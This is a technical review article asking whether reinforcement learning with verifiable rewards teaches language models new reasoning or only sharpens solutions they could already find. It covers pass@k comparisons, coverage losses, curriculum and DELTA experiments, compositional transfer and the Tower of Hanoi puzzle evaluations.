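With one sample per problem, the trained models did better. The base models overtook them as the number of samples grew, usually after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 samples per problem. On AIME 2024, a trained model that started nearly 30 points ahead also eventually fell behind. The results for programming and images followed the same pattern.

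To watch the change happen, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
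| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Coverage fell even on the problems used for training. Single-attempt accuracy at first improved on new problems too, but after step 150 it rose another 16 points on the training problems and only 3 on the new ones. Five other training algorithms gave similar results to GRPO at 150 steps. Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's. It still trailed at large k, so less varied answers accounted for only part of the loss.

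### Looking for the same solutions in the base model

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved, since a base model might do well at large k by solving different problems from its trained version. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

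The researchers then read chains of thought to see whether the base model had reached its rare correct answers by luck. On GSM8K, each model had 25 problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of its 25, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. On AIME 2024, after one doubtful case was excluded, the base model had a sound chain for five of its six hardest solved problems, and the trained model for four of its six. These samples are small, but they are evidence against dismissing the base model's successes as guesses.

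It is not always clear what counts as a sound chain of reasoning. One of the base model's chains that Yue and colleagues print as correct is about a town of 900 residents and asks how many own all four of certain items. After two failed attempts, the model sets up the right equation but adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 to get 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel when it subtracts, so it gets the correct answer, 73. A strict marker would reject the working even though the method is sound.

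Yue and colleagues also measured how readily the base model would have written the trained model's chains. Their measure, perplexity, is

exp(−(1/T) · Σ log P(yₜ)),

where T is the number of tokens and P(yₜ) is the probability that the base model gives to token t after reading everything before it. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. For two AIME problems, with 16 chains from each model, the trained model's chains had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the base model's own chains. To the base model, they looked like its own more typical work.

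The perplexity evidence is weaker than the curves, partly because it comes from only two problems. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so a single unlikely step can barely change it. If one decisive token in a 1,000-token chain with a perplexity of 1.20 became a million times less likely, the perplexity would rise only to about 1.22, but the base model would need a million times as many attempts to write the chain.

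Distillation, unlike RLVR, did increase coverage in a Qwen model. In distillation, a model learns from chains written by a stronger model, which can include solutions the weaker model might never have produced itself. The Qwen model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, scored well above its base model at every k. The test can therefore detect an increase in coverage, which makes the lack of one after RLVR more informative.

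### What eight bits of learning mean

Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts and its trained version solves it almost every time. The probability of success has risen by a factor of about 256, or 2⁸. If one path accounts for the successes, training has supplied about eight bits of information about that path. By Achille and Soatto's measure, this is real learning, and it makes the search about 256 times shorter. Yue and colleagues would not count it as new reasoning ability, because the base model could already find the solution.

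Both descriptions are right, but the base model would have supplied 158 of the 166 bits needed to pick out a ten-token answer, leaving only eight.

Eight bits is also more than RLVR typically adds across a whole benchmark. Yue and colleagues found that on new problems, the base model with 256 attempts scored about 43 points higher than the trained models with one attempt, for all six algorithms. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) later reported that a GRPO-trained model solved 39.6% of a set of olympiad problems with one attempt, while its base model solved 38.5% with two. By that comparison, training added about one bit on average. The gain varies widely between problems, since one that the base model solves half the time can gain at most one bit, while a very hard one could gain ten or more.

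Some of these bits have little to do with reasoning. A verifier usually checks one place for the answer, such as inside a box, and base models often put it elsewhere. Chen and colleagues found that accepting a correct answer in any box raised the base model's scores on every benchmark, so they attribute part of the early gain from RLVR to better presentation.

Whether the remaining bits amount to a strategy depends on whether they help with new problems. A strategy has to be reusable, but it can be one that the base model already used occasionally. In Yue and colleagues' own experiment, single-attempt accuracy on new problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, which memorised answers can't explain. A trained model that carries out a method correctly every time differs in an important way from a base model that does so once in 50 attempts, even if both can perform the same steps.

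### Checking the chain as well as the answer

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the curves cross because pass@k counts correct answers even when the reasoning is bad. It replaces pass@k with CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct.

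Wen and colleagues applied it to Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with an RLVR method called DAPO, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. That was too many chains for people to read, so an 8-billion-parameter model judged each one several times. They then scored the chains under three separate rules, counting a chain as correct if any judgement accepted it, if most did, or only if all did.

The base model caught up as before on ordinary pass@k, but on the stricter measure the trained model kept a clear lead at every k on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 problems are the better test because they appeared after the base model's training data ended. The models differed little on two easier benchmarks because the base model soon found sound solutions too. Training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues think this is because many of Minerva's problems are about physics and have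 free-form answers, while the training problems were purely mathematical and had whole-number answers.

They also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve the chains. Let α be the probability that a correct chain leads to a correct answer, β the probability that a flawed chain does, and p the share of chains that are correct. With large groups, the average advantage of a correct chain is

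(1 − p)(α − β)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β, so training favours correct chains on average. If α is 0.9 and β is 0.2, for example, a flawed chain still earns the reward a fifth of the time, but it earns it less often than a correct one. The argument fails on problems where a shortcut gives the right answer more reliably than careful work does. It is also compatible with Yue and colleagues' view, because the sound chains that training favours must already occur for the model to sample them.

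In Wen and colleagues' training run, the model eventually answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial share of the chains of thought behind those answers were still flawed. A sound chain and a flawed one earn the same reward if both end in the right answer.

The study's main weakness is its judge, which sometimes gave different verdicts on the same chain. Wen and colleagues checked only a selection of its decisions by hand. They count a chain as correct only if it is both complete and accurate, so a terse solution that skips steps can fail. If RLVR trains a model to write out more of its working, the model's score will rise even if its underlying method stays the same. The persistent lead on AIME 2025 shows that the base model seldom or never wrote a full solution that the judge accepted, but it does not show that the model was unable to solve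 the problem.

### Training for longer

RLVR runs may also have been too short or too narrow to discover anything. In 2025, NVIDIA researchers tested this with ProRL, a method for prolonged reinforcement learning. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought. A later version trained for 3,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and logic puzzles. To keep the model exploring, ProRL penalises it for moving too far from a reference copy of itself and periodically replaces that copy with a newer one. The researchers reported that the trained model could solve problems that the starting model could not.

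Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on ProRL, then examined the ProRL models question by question in *The Invisible Leash*, using between 1,024 and 16,384 samples per question. Of 3,404 questions, the later model solved 48 that its starting model had never solved, and failed 175 that its starting model had solved. Only 9 of the 48 gains were in mathematics.

Results on the puzzles varied by task. On a hard set of graph-colouring problems, where neighbouring points must have different colours, ProRL raised accuracy with one attempt from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of task, including colouring graphs with 20 points, the trained model kept its lead even with the largest number of attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, the trained model solved 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the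 base model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the base model solved 40%.

The gains on some tasks support ProRL's claim that RLVR can extend what a model solves within a realistic budget. But Wu and colleagues examined eight trained models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and found more losses than gains in every one. The difference was small for the largest models. One had 23 losses and 8 gains, and another had 23 losses and 16 gains.

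Wu and colleagues also trained one base model on the same dataset in two ways, with DAPO and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given solutions. On Minerva, DAPO scored 41% with one attempt and supervised fine-tuning scored 36%. With 256 attempts, supervised fine-tuning led by 67% to 55%. So the base model could have gained coverage from that dataset, but it didn't with DAPO.

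### Problems gained and problems lost

A model can learn to solve new problems even as its total coverage falls, if it loses the ability to solve a larger number of others. Chen and colleagues looked for such gains by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 problems for 20 epochs (passes through the data). They tested it on 976 other problems with 256 samples each. The base model had failed every attempt on 265 of these. After two epochs, the trained model solved 70 of the 265 at least once. By the end of training it solved only 38 of them, and it no longer solved 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve.

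The 70 gains are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem, because a problem can look newly solved by chance. If a model's chance of solving a problem stays at 0.3% per attempt, it has a 46% chance of failing all 256 attempts in the first test and a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in the second. About a quarter of such problems would therefore look newly solved even though the model hadn't changed.

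Chen and colleagues estimate how easily chance could explain each case. If a problem has no correct answers in the first 256 samples and c in the next 256, and the true rate hasn't changed, the probability that all c fall in the second set is

(256 choose c)/(512 choose c).

This probability is 50% for one correct answer, 25% for two and 3% for five. Of the 70 problems gained, 43 had only one correct answer and 3 had five or more. With several hundred problems tested, one or two cases with five or more correct answers could also arise by chance.

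The evidence for losses is much stronger than the evidence for gains. By chance alone, the two would be about equally common, but at the end of training there were 32 losses on problems that the base model had solved at least five times, compared with 3 gains of the same strength. Chen and colleagues point out that 68 problems counted as gained at two or more successive checkpoints, but these repeated gains could still be due to chance because every comparison uses the same 256 failures by the base model.

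Chen and colleagues' training experiment gives better support for their view. A problem's pass@k rises with its success rate p at the rate k(1 − p)^(k−1), which for large k is almost zero unless p is tiny. If one in eight attempts succeeds, at least one of 256 attempts is practically certain to succeed, so further training on that problem can't extend coverage. It can still make the model's answers less varied, which they call overtraining. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, coverage at 256 samples rose above the base model's on the harder benchmarks. Training only on problems that the model solved more often generally lowered coverage.

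One RLVR method gives most weight to problems with few or no successes. On AIME 2025, it raised coverage from 53.3% to 63.3%, or from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems. On three larger benchmarks, coverage stayed within half a percentage point of the base model's. These results are evidence that RLVR need not reduce coverage, but only weak evidence that it adds much. They come from single runs with one 7-billion-parameter model.

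### How training loses rare solutions

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, July 2026) reports that most of the losses are on problems that the base model solves in fewer than 10% of attempts but has a reasonable chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. If the success rate is 1%, there is a 92% chance that all eight attempts in a group fail. GRPO then gets no signal from the problem, so nothing counteracts the changes that come from training on easier problems. Those changes make the rare successful method less likely before training can reinforce it.

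The same reasoning applies less directly to test problems, which the model never attempts in training. Training can eliminate rare solutions to these problems only by changing the weights that the model uses for every problem. As training shifts the model towards the methods that most often earn rewards, the model may stop using approaches that are needed only for unusual problems.

Zhou tested a remedy that keeps the model close to its base version on problems the base model failed in all eight attempts. In three training runs, coverage at 256 samples averaged 73.0%, compared with 68.3% for ordinary GRPO and 69.1% for the base model. These figures need independent confirmation. The paper reports 654 lost problems in the vulnerable group but only 201 among all problems, which can't both be right if they cover the same test. Its averages for the base model and GRPO on the main benchmark also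 match Yue and colleagues' results to the decimal.

Zhou's remedy protects the problems on which all attempts fail, while Chen and colleagues concentrate training on them. Both hold that RLVR should treat a problem with no observed success differently from one that the model already solves reliably.

Larger groups of samples are another possible remedy, because they are more likely to include a rare success. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified model that chooses a single token. They showed that the tokens sampled in an update always shift probability towards correct choices overall, while unsampled tokens can shift it either way. On average, a token with probability p contributes p²(1 − p)^N to the unsampled part, and this contribution shrinks as the number of samples N grows. In their simulation, with 10,000 correct tokens out of 128,000, no correct token lost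 probability when the groups were very large.

Liu and colleagues continued training a ProRL model whose progress had stalled, and raised its average math score from about 62 to nearly 63 by increasing the group from 16 to 512 sampled answers per problem. Training had therefore not reached a hard limit, but an average score doesn't measure whether the model kept its rare solutions. Yue and colleagues had earlier increased the group from 8 to 32 and found slightly better coverage, though the base model still overtook the trained one.

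### What success at large k measures

Any sampler that gives every token some probability will eventually write a correct answer, so pass@k approaches 100% for all such models as k grows. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that their base models succeed within a practical number of samples, 128 or 1,024. That reply is good for programs and for answers that are hard to guess, but weak for AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A blind guesser with 1,024 attempts per problem would solve about 64% of the problems, or 19 of 30. Yue and colleagues' trained 7-billion-parameter model also solved 19, and its base model solved 23.

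Blind guessing would score almost 100% on AIME 2024 with 8,192 attempts per problem. In Wu and colleagues' tests with that many samples, ProRL's starting model scored 93.3% and the trained model 83.3%, both below the score expected from blind guessing. The models' answers may still have come from real solutions, but a comparison with this many samples partly favors models whose wrong answers are more varied. Wu and colleagues found that some RLVR models give fewer distinct final answers, which would reduce lucky guesses as well as rare solutions.

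Lucky answers can't explain the whole pattern, since the curves also cross in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests. They still crossed on AIME 2024 after Yue and colleagues removed 12 problems that the base model could sometimes answer without writing out any reasoning.

A harder problem is that even a large k sets an arbitrary boundary between old abilities and new ones. Suppose training makes two solutions reliable, one that the base model found once in 100 attempts and another that it found once in a million. With 256 samples, the base model will probably find the first, which would then count as old, and almost certainly miss the second, which would count as new. Yet the two gains, about 7 and 20 bits, differ only in degree. Even 256 straight failures rule out only success rates above about 1.2%, with 95% confidence.

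Pass@k at large k is therefore a reasonable measure of how many problems a model can solve within a stated sampling budget, but a poor measure of reasoning. The comparisons are good evidence that the RLVR recipes of 2025, applied to open models of up to 32 billion parameters, mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already find, and often made them lose some rare ones. They don't show that RLVR can't produce a new strategy, because most of these models trained on problems the base model could already sometimes solve. A stronger test starts with problems that the base model almost never solves and whose answers are too complex to guess, as in DELTA, a set of programming problems designed for this purpose.

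## Training on problems the base model never solves

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it failed on every earlier attempt. Each answer is a program that must pass a set of tests. A computer generates the problems, so the researchers can control exactly what kinds the model trains on.

The main experiment by Sun and colleagues uses Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which players build factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a tape, a row of colours. A factory can remove the colour at the front of the tape, add a colour at the end, and choose the robot's next stop based on the colour it removed. They invented a text language to describe factories and wrote their own puzzles, so no model could have seen solutions in this form.

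In a family of puzzles called HAS, the factory must accept a robot if its tape contains a certain sequence, such as blue, red, red, red, and reject it otherwise. The sequence differs from problem to problem. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, solved none of the 100 test problems with 128 attempts at each. After training on 742 other HAS problems, it solved all 100.

The 12,800 failures imply, with 95% confidence, that the model's average success rate before training was below about 1 in 4,000. Training therefore raised that rate by a factor of at least 4,000, or about 12 bits. In the overtraining study, the gain from ordinary RLVR was about one bit.

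### Getting the first successes

Sun and colleagues first rewarded only fully correct programs, and the model made no progress because every attempt failed and RLVR had nothing to reinforce. They then gave partial credit for the share of tests that a program passed. This helped for about 100 steps, but the model still almost never wrote a fully correct program. Partial credit is an imprecise measure of correctness here, because a program that rejects every robot passes all the tests in which rejection is right.

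Those 100 steps were still useful as a warm-up. When Sun and colleagues went back to rewarding only correct programs, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. They call this grokking, a term previously used for small networks that memorise their training examples and only much later generalise. A 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model showed the same pattern.

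Gradual progress could also produce the sudden rise in the curve, which Sun and colleagues think is when the model discovers the key strategy. Each training step used 16 programs for each of 48 problems. If 0.01% of programs are correct, only about one step in 13 contains a correct program to learn from. If 1% are correct, about seven of the 48 problems in every step have at least one, so progress speeds up as the model improves. If the success rate doubled at regular intervals from 0.01% to 100%, half of the doublings would happen below 1%, where the curve looks flat.

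Partial credit didn't work for every family. In PREPEND, the factory has to put a sequence at the front of the tape, but it can add colours only at the end. One solution is to add a marker followed by the new sequence, then move the original colours from front to back until the marker reaches the front. The model learned to pass a few more tests, but it never wrote a fully correct program.

Training on easier families can also produce the first successes, if those families are similar enough to the target. Sun and colleagues trained the model on three basic families, then on one of two intermediate families of about equal difficulty, and finally on HAS. The model mastered HAS almost completely when the intermediate family involved matching patterns of colours, but its success rate stayed low when that family involved treating colours as binary digits and comparing the numbers.

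A teacher model can also supply the first successes. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics. In each of three rounds, the model first attempted every training problem up to 256 times, to find those it solved rarely or never. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and the smaller model learned to imitate them before training with ordinary GRPO. On three benchmarks, this raised coverage with 256 samples by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

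Across the five models, 538 test problems had no correct answer before training. After training, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 others they had solved before. Gains outnumber losses by far more than chance would explain, so most of the gains are probably real.

Some of these gains may not be gains in reasoning. With 256 attempts per problem, two of the starting models solved only 10% and 12% of AIME 2025, while guessing random integers from 0 to 999 as many times would have solved about 23%. Many of the models' attempts probably ended without a usable answer, and a few dozen complete solutions could teach a model to end with one. Cai and colleagues compared the full method only with the starting models and ordinary RLVR, so the effect of the teacher's solutions alone is unknown. Their count of 86 unsolved problems for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before training also looks wrong,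 because the model's coverage scores imply 53.

### An old idea in a new language

Sun and colleagues print two attempts at the same HAS problem, one before training and one after. The factory has to find the sequence blue, red, red, red.

The model's first attempt already includes a plan for a finite-state machine whose states record how much of the sequence has appeared so far. But its program rejects the robot at the first colour that doesn't fit, so it could accept only tapes that begin with the sequence. The program also leaves out the keywords that specify the type of machine at each stop, which alone may have made it fail.

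In the second attempt, a colour that doesn't fit sends the robot back to an earlier state. For example, if the factory has read blue and red and the next colour is blue, it treats the new blue as a possible start of the sequence. This is a standard textbook method for finding a string in a text. The second attempt also includes the missing keywords.

A model that goes from 12,800 failures to solving every problem has gained an ability by any practical standard. But in this example, the model had the main idea from the start, and training corrected how it carried out that idea in an unfamiliar language. One pair of attempts can't show whether this was typical, but it does show that a model can have the right strategy and still fail every time because of one persistent mistake.

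### Harder, combined and unfamiliar problems

A new strategy is more valuable if it also works on problems unlike those in training. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had already tested this in mathematics, using 40 problem generators and three kinds of transfer adapted from Margaret Boden's classification of creativity.

Exploratory transfer applies a known method to a harder case. For example, a model trained to count the rectangles in an octagon has to count those in a twelve-sided figure. Compositional transfer combines methods learned separately. A model trained to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and to find the roots of polynomials might then have to find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. The polynomials factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.

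Transformative transfer requires a different approach. In one training problem, the model counts the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. It can list the six combinations of letters and count the arrangements of each. The test problem asks for the number of words of length n when there are n − 1 copies of each of three letters. The list would have 18 combinations for n = 5 and 228 for n = 20. A quicker method is to take all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that use only one letter, which gives 3ⁿ − 3.

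After reinforcement learning, Qwen models improved clearly on exploratory problems, only a little on compositional ones, and hardly or not at all on transformative ones. One possible reason is that listing combinations also solves the word problem if the model has time to finish. A reward for correct answers alone therefore favours the shorter method only when the list becomes too long or the model makes mistakes in it.

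DELTA repeats the three tests with programs that predict the positions of objects bouncing inside containers. Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on six kinds of simple scene, each with one complication, such as gravity or a rotating container. Its success rate on the training problems jumped to about 70% after roughly 200 steps. The table shows the trained model's results on new scenes.

| Type of transfer | New scenes | Solved |
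|---|---|---|
| None | same kinds, basic level | 70–85% |
| Exploratory | same kinds, easy level | 50–75% |
| Exploratory | same kinds, medium level | 15–50% |
| Exploratory | same kinds, hard level | under 10% |
| Compositional | two complications at once | 60–70% |
| Transformative | special periodic motion | near 0% |

Before training, the model solved almost none of the scenes with two complications. Sun and colleagues think the trained model did better here than in *OMEGA* because a program can often handle two complications by joining two pieces of code, while a math problem may need a new line of reasoning to connect the methods.

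The failure on periodic motion is harder to interpret. In those scenes, an object shuttles back and forth between two polygons that rotate together, and the polygons turn by a whole number of sides during each crossing. Noticing this pattern makes the problem simple, but an accurate general simulation would also give the right positions. The model's programs may therefore have failed because they were inaccurate, not because the model missed the pattern.

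These transfer results also provide little evidence about strategies learned from scratch. The starting model could already solve some of the basic bouncing scenes, and Sun and colleagues tested the trained HAS model only on other HAS problems.

### Small gains over many steps

A model can fail at a long problem even if it knows how to do every step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, call this the multiplicative barrier. If a problem has M steps, and the model gets step j right with probability pⱼ independently of the others, its chance of getting all of them right is

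P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_M.

With ten steps and 80% accuracy on each, the chance of getting every step right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 98%, the chance rises to 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. Over 100 steps, the same improvement raises the chance of success from about one in five billion to 13%. The log-probability of success increases by 0.29 bits per step, which adds up to 29 bits over 100 steps. A researcher who saw only the final answers could easily conclude that the model had learned something entirely new.

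Wang and colleagues tested this with four systems of rules in unfamiliar notation. In one, each letter stands for a number from 0 to 25, and combining two groups of three letters means adding them position by position, starting again at 0 after 25. ACZ combined with BBC is therefore BDB. The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on 12,800 problems with a single operation and tested them on 800 problems with two to five operations.

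The starting models failed some problems in all 128 attempts. The trained models solved 22.6% of these problems at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6% was 60%. Success rates on whole problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96. In making their gains, the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations that they had previously done well.

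Wang and colleagues accept that RLVR "may not impart novel knowledge", but they count this as a new capability because, in their view, a model that fails despite exhaustive sampling doesn't have the capability at all. However, 128 attempts are far from exhaustive. In their example, a model with 30% accuracy on each of five steps solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time, so it would probably fail all 128 attempts but succeed at least once in 1,000.

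### Learning to combine steps

A model that can do each step of a problem accurately will still fail if it doesn't combine the steps. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied this with functions that change strings of letters. For example, f might reverse a string and g might repeat its first letter, so g(f(cat)) is "ttac". They first taught a model the individual functions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on combinations of them.

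The model learned to work out new combinations, including ones with more functions than the combinations it had trained on. It could also combine skills in a different task where it had learned only the individual skills. Training it to predict the next token on the same data produced none of these results.

Yuan and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning on the individual functions alone did not teach the model to combine them. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, whose models trained only on single operations and then solved longer problems. The results probably differ because the longer problems in Wang and colleagues' test repeat one operation, like adding up a column of numbers. Most models already know how to do that, so accuracy was the main obstacle. Yuan and colleagues' model apparently had to learn how to combine the functions.

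Reinforcement learning may work only if the model has already seen some combined examples. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a model that first learned the separate parts of a chain of calculations and was then trained with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. It improved substantially if its earlier training included two-part chains, and otherwise did not improve at all. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. The results may differ because a model that has never combined anything gets no reward on a three-part chain but may sometimes succeed at combining two functions.

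*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on combined tasks because this also improves the individual skills, while training on individual skills may not be enough for combined tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) applied this idea to ordinary mathematics problems, joined in pairs so that the second problem needs the answer to the first. Models trained on these pairs did better on chains of three problems than models trained on single problems. The gain was largest for a 4-billion-parameter model, from 40% to 69%, and smallest for a 14-billion-parameter model, from 70% to 80%.

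That gain could come from combining problems better or from solving each part more reliably. If the three parts are independent and equally hard, 40% on the chain corresponds to 74% on each part, and 69% corresponds to 89%. Distinguishing these explanations requires measuring accuracy on each part separately. If the chain improves by more than the parts can account for, the model has also become better at combining them.

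The form of a problem offers another way to tell. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. A solution that uses four numbers always has three operations, but they can be arranged differently. In (8 − 2) × (3 + 1) = 24, the two brackets can be worked out in either order. In 2 × (3 × (5 − 1)) = 24, each multiplication depends on the result of the bracket inside it.

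The models learned balanced arrangements like the first before deep, one-sided ones, and continued to have trouble when most of the work was on the right, as in the second. Success therefore depended on the arrangement as well as the number of steps and the accuracy of each. The models also solved arrangements not seen in training, so they had learned more than a fixed list of patterns. Their trouble with particular arrangements suggests that planning a solution is partly separate from carrying out its steps.

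*Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes similar evidence from Qin and colleagues, who divided mathematical problem solving into planning, execution and verification. Reinforcement learning mainly made the models better at carrying out solutions to problems they already knew how to solve, but weak planning still limited them on less familiar ones.

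## What models write when they think longer

A chain of thought contains a model's plans and the steps that carry them out, so researchers have tried to tell search from strategy by reading the chains. Puzzles suit this work because a program can check every move a model writes, and researchers can count the positions the model might have to search.

### Four puzzles and a collapse

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI on four puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap ends of a row by sliding or jumping into a single gap. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their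 own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player restacks blocks in a new order.

Each model had 25 attempts at each size of puzzle. On small puzzles, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models, or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds failed on large ones. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks, which take 255 moves, but almost none with nine. Accuracy collapsed much sooner in Checker Jumping, at four checkers of each colour (24 moves), and in River Crossing, at three pairs (11 moves).

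The models' chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles grew, then became shorter near the size at which accuracy collapsed, although most were well below the limit of 64,000 tokens. The drop in length was largest in o3-mini.

Shojaee and colleagues then extracted every solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried in its chains and checked each one with a simulator. On easy puzzles, the model often found the answer early and then tried wrong ones. On medium puzzles, correct solutions mostly came after wrong ones, as they would in guided search. On the hardest puzzles, the model found no correct solution and often stuck with an early wrong one, whereas brute-force search would have moved on to the next candidate.

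Giving the models an algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues consider this surprising, since carrying out an algorithm should be much easier than finding one. This is fair for Tower of Hanoi, where they supplied the standard efficient method. But their algorithm for Checker Jumping tries every legal move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model that followed it would still have to carry out the whole search itself.

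### Why Tower of Hanoi is long but not hard

To move n disks, the player moves the n − 1 smaller disks to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves,

M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1,

which gives M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the answer, so ten disks take 1,023 moves and twenty take 1,048,575.

None of these moves requires a search. The player can move the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, then make the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk, and repeat. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, therefore gives the puzzle a branching factor of 1, meaning one option at each step. In Blocks World, the number of options grows with the square of the number of blocks, and no known method quickly finds the shortest solution to every large puzzle.

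Even a solver without the rule could solve the puzzle, because ten disks have only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, legal arrangements, and a computer can visit all of them in well under a second.

Proper time also separates the length of the answer from the difficulty of the search. If a model picks the right move 99.9% of the time, it has a 36% chance of getting all 1,023 moves right, and its proper time is 1,023/0.36, or about 2,850 moves. That is less than three times the length of the answer, even though the model's accuracy would drop steeply as the puzzle grew.

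| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

A solver's accuracy can therefore collapse even when it knows exactly what to do. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain size. They expected genuine reasoning to decline gradually, and took abrupt failure as a sign of pattern matching. But their formula for success at Tower of Hanoi is p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1, where p is the chance of getting each move right and n is the number of disks. It predicts an abrupt decline for any solver that occasionally makes a mistake.

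A constant error rate doesn't fit the 2025 results, however. With ten disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically made its first mistake around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate it would solve the five-disk puzzle only 73% of the time, but it almost always succeeded. With twelve disks, it sometimes failed before move 50. The model evidently made errors at a higher rate on larger puzzles, even in the early moves.

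Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose an explanation. They suggest that attention gives a little weight to irrelevant tokens, and that these small errors add up over a long context until the network picks a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable parameters, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of plausible wrong directions. When q is 2, it reduces to

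accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)),

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is almost 100% at 30 steps, 63% at 100 and 11% at 300.

Raju and Netrapalli tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with a complete rule in the prompt. On move 12, for example, the model writes 12 in binary as 1100, finds the last 1 in the third place from the right, and moves disk 3. Accuracy still collapsed, and the formula fitted the accuracy curve well. This is good evidence that having to find a method didn't cause the failure, but weaker evidence for the proposed cause, because Raju and Netrapalli inferred the noise from the models' accuracy and didn't measure attention directly.

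### Output limits, impossible puzzles and programs

Lawsen objected that some of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* required answers longer than the token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a twelve-disk answer takes 41,000 tokens, but a thirteen-disk answer takes 82,000, which exceeds the limit. Shojaee and colleagues later removed the puzzles with more than twelve disks. But an eight-disk answer needs only about 2,600 tokens, and the models typically made their first mistake after 40 or 50 of its 255 moves. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also reports failures at Tower of Hanoi in a test where no answer reached the token limit.

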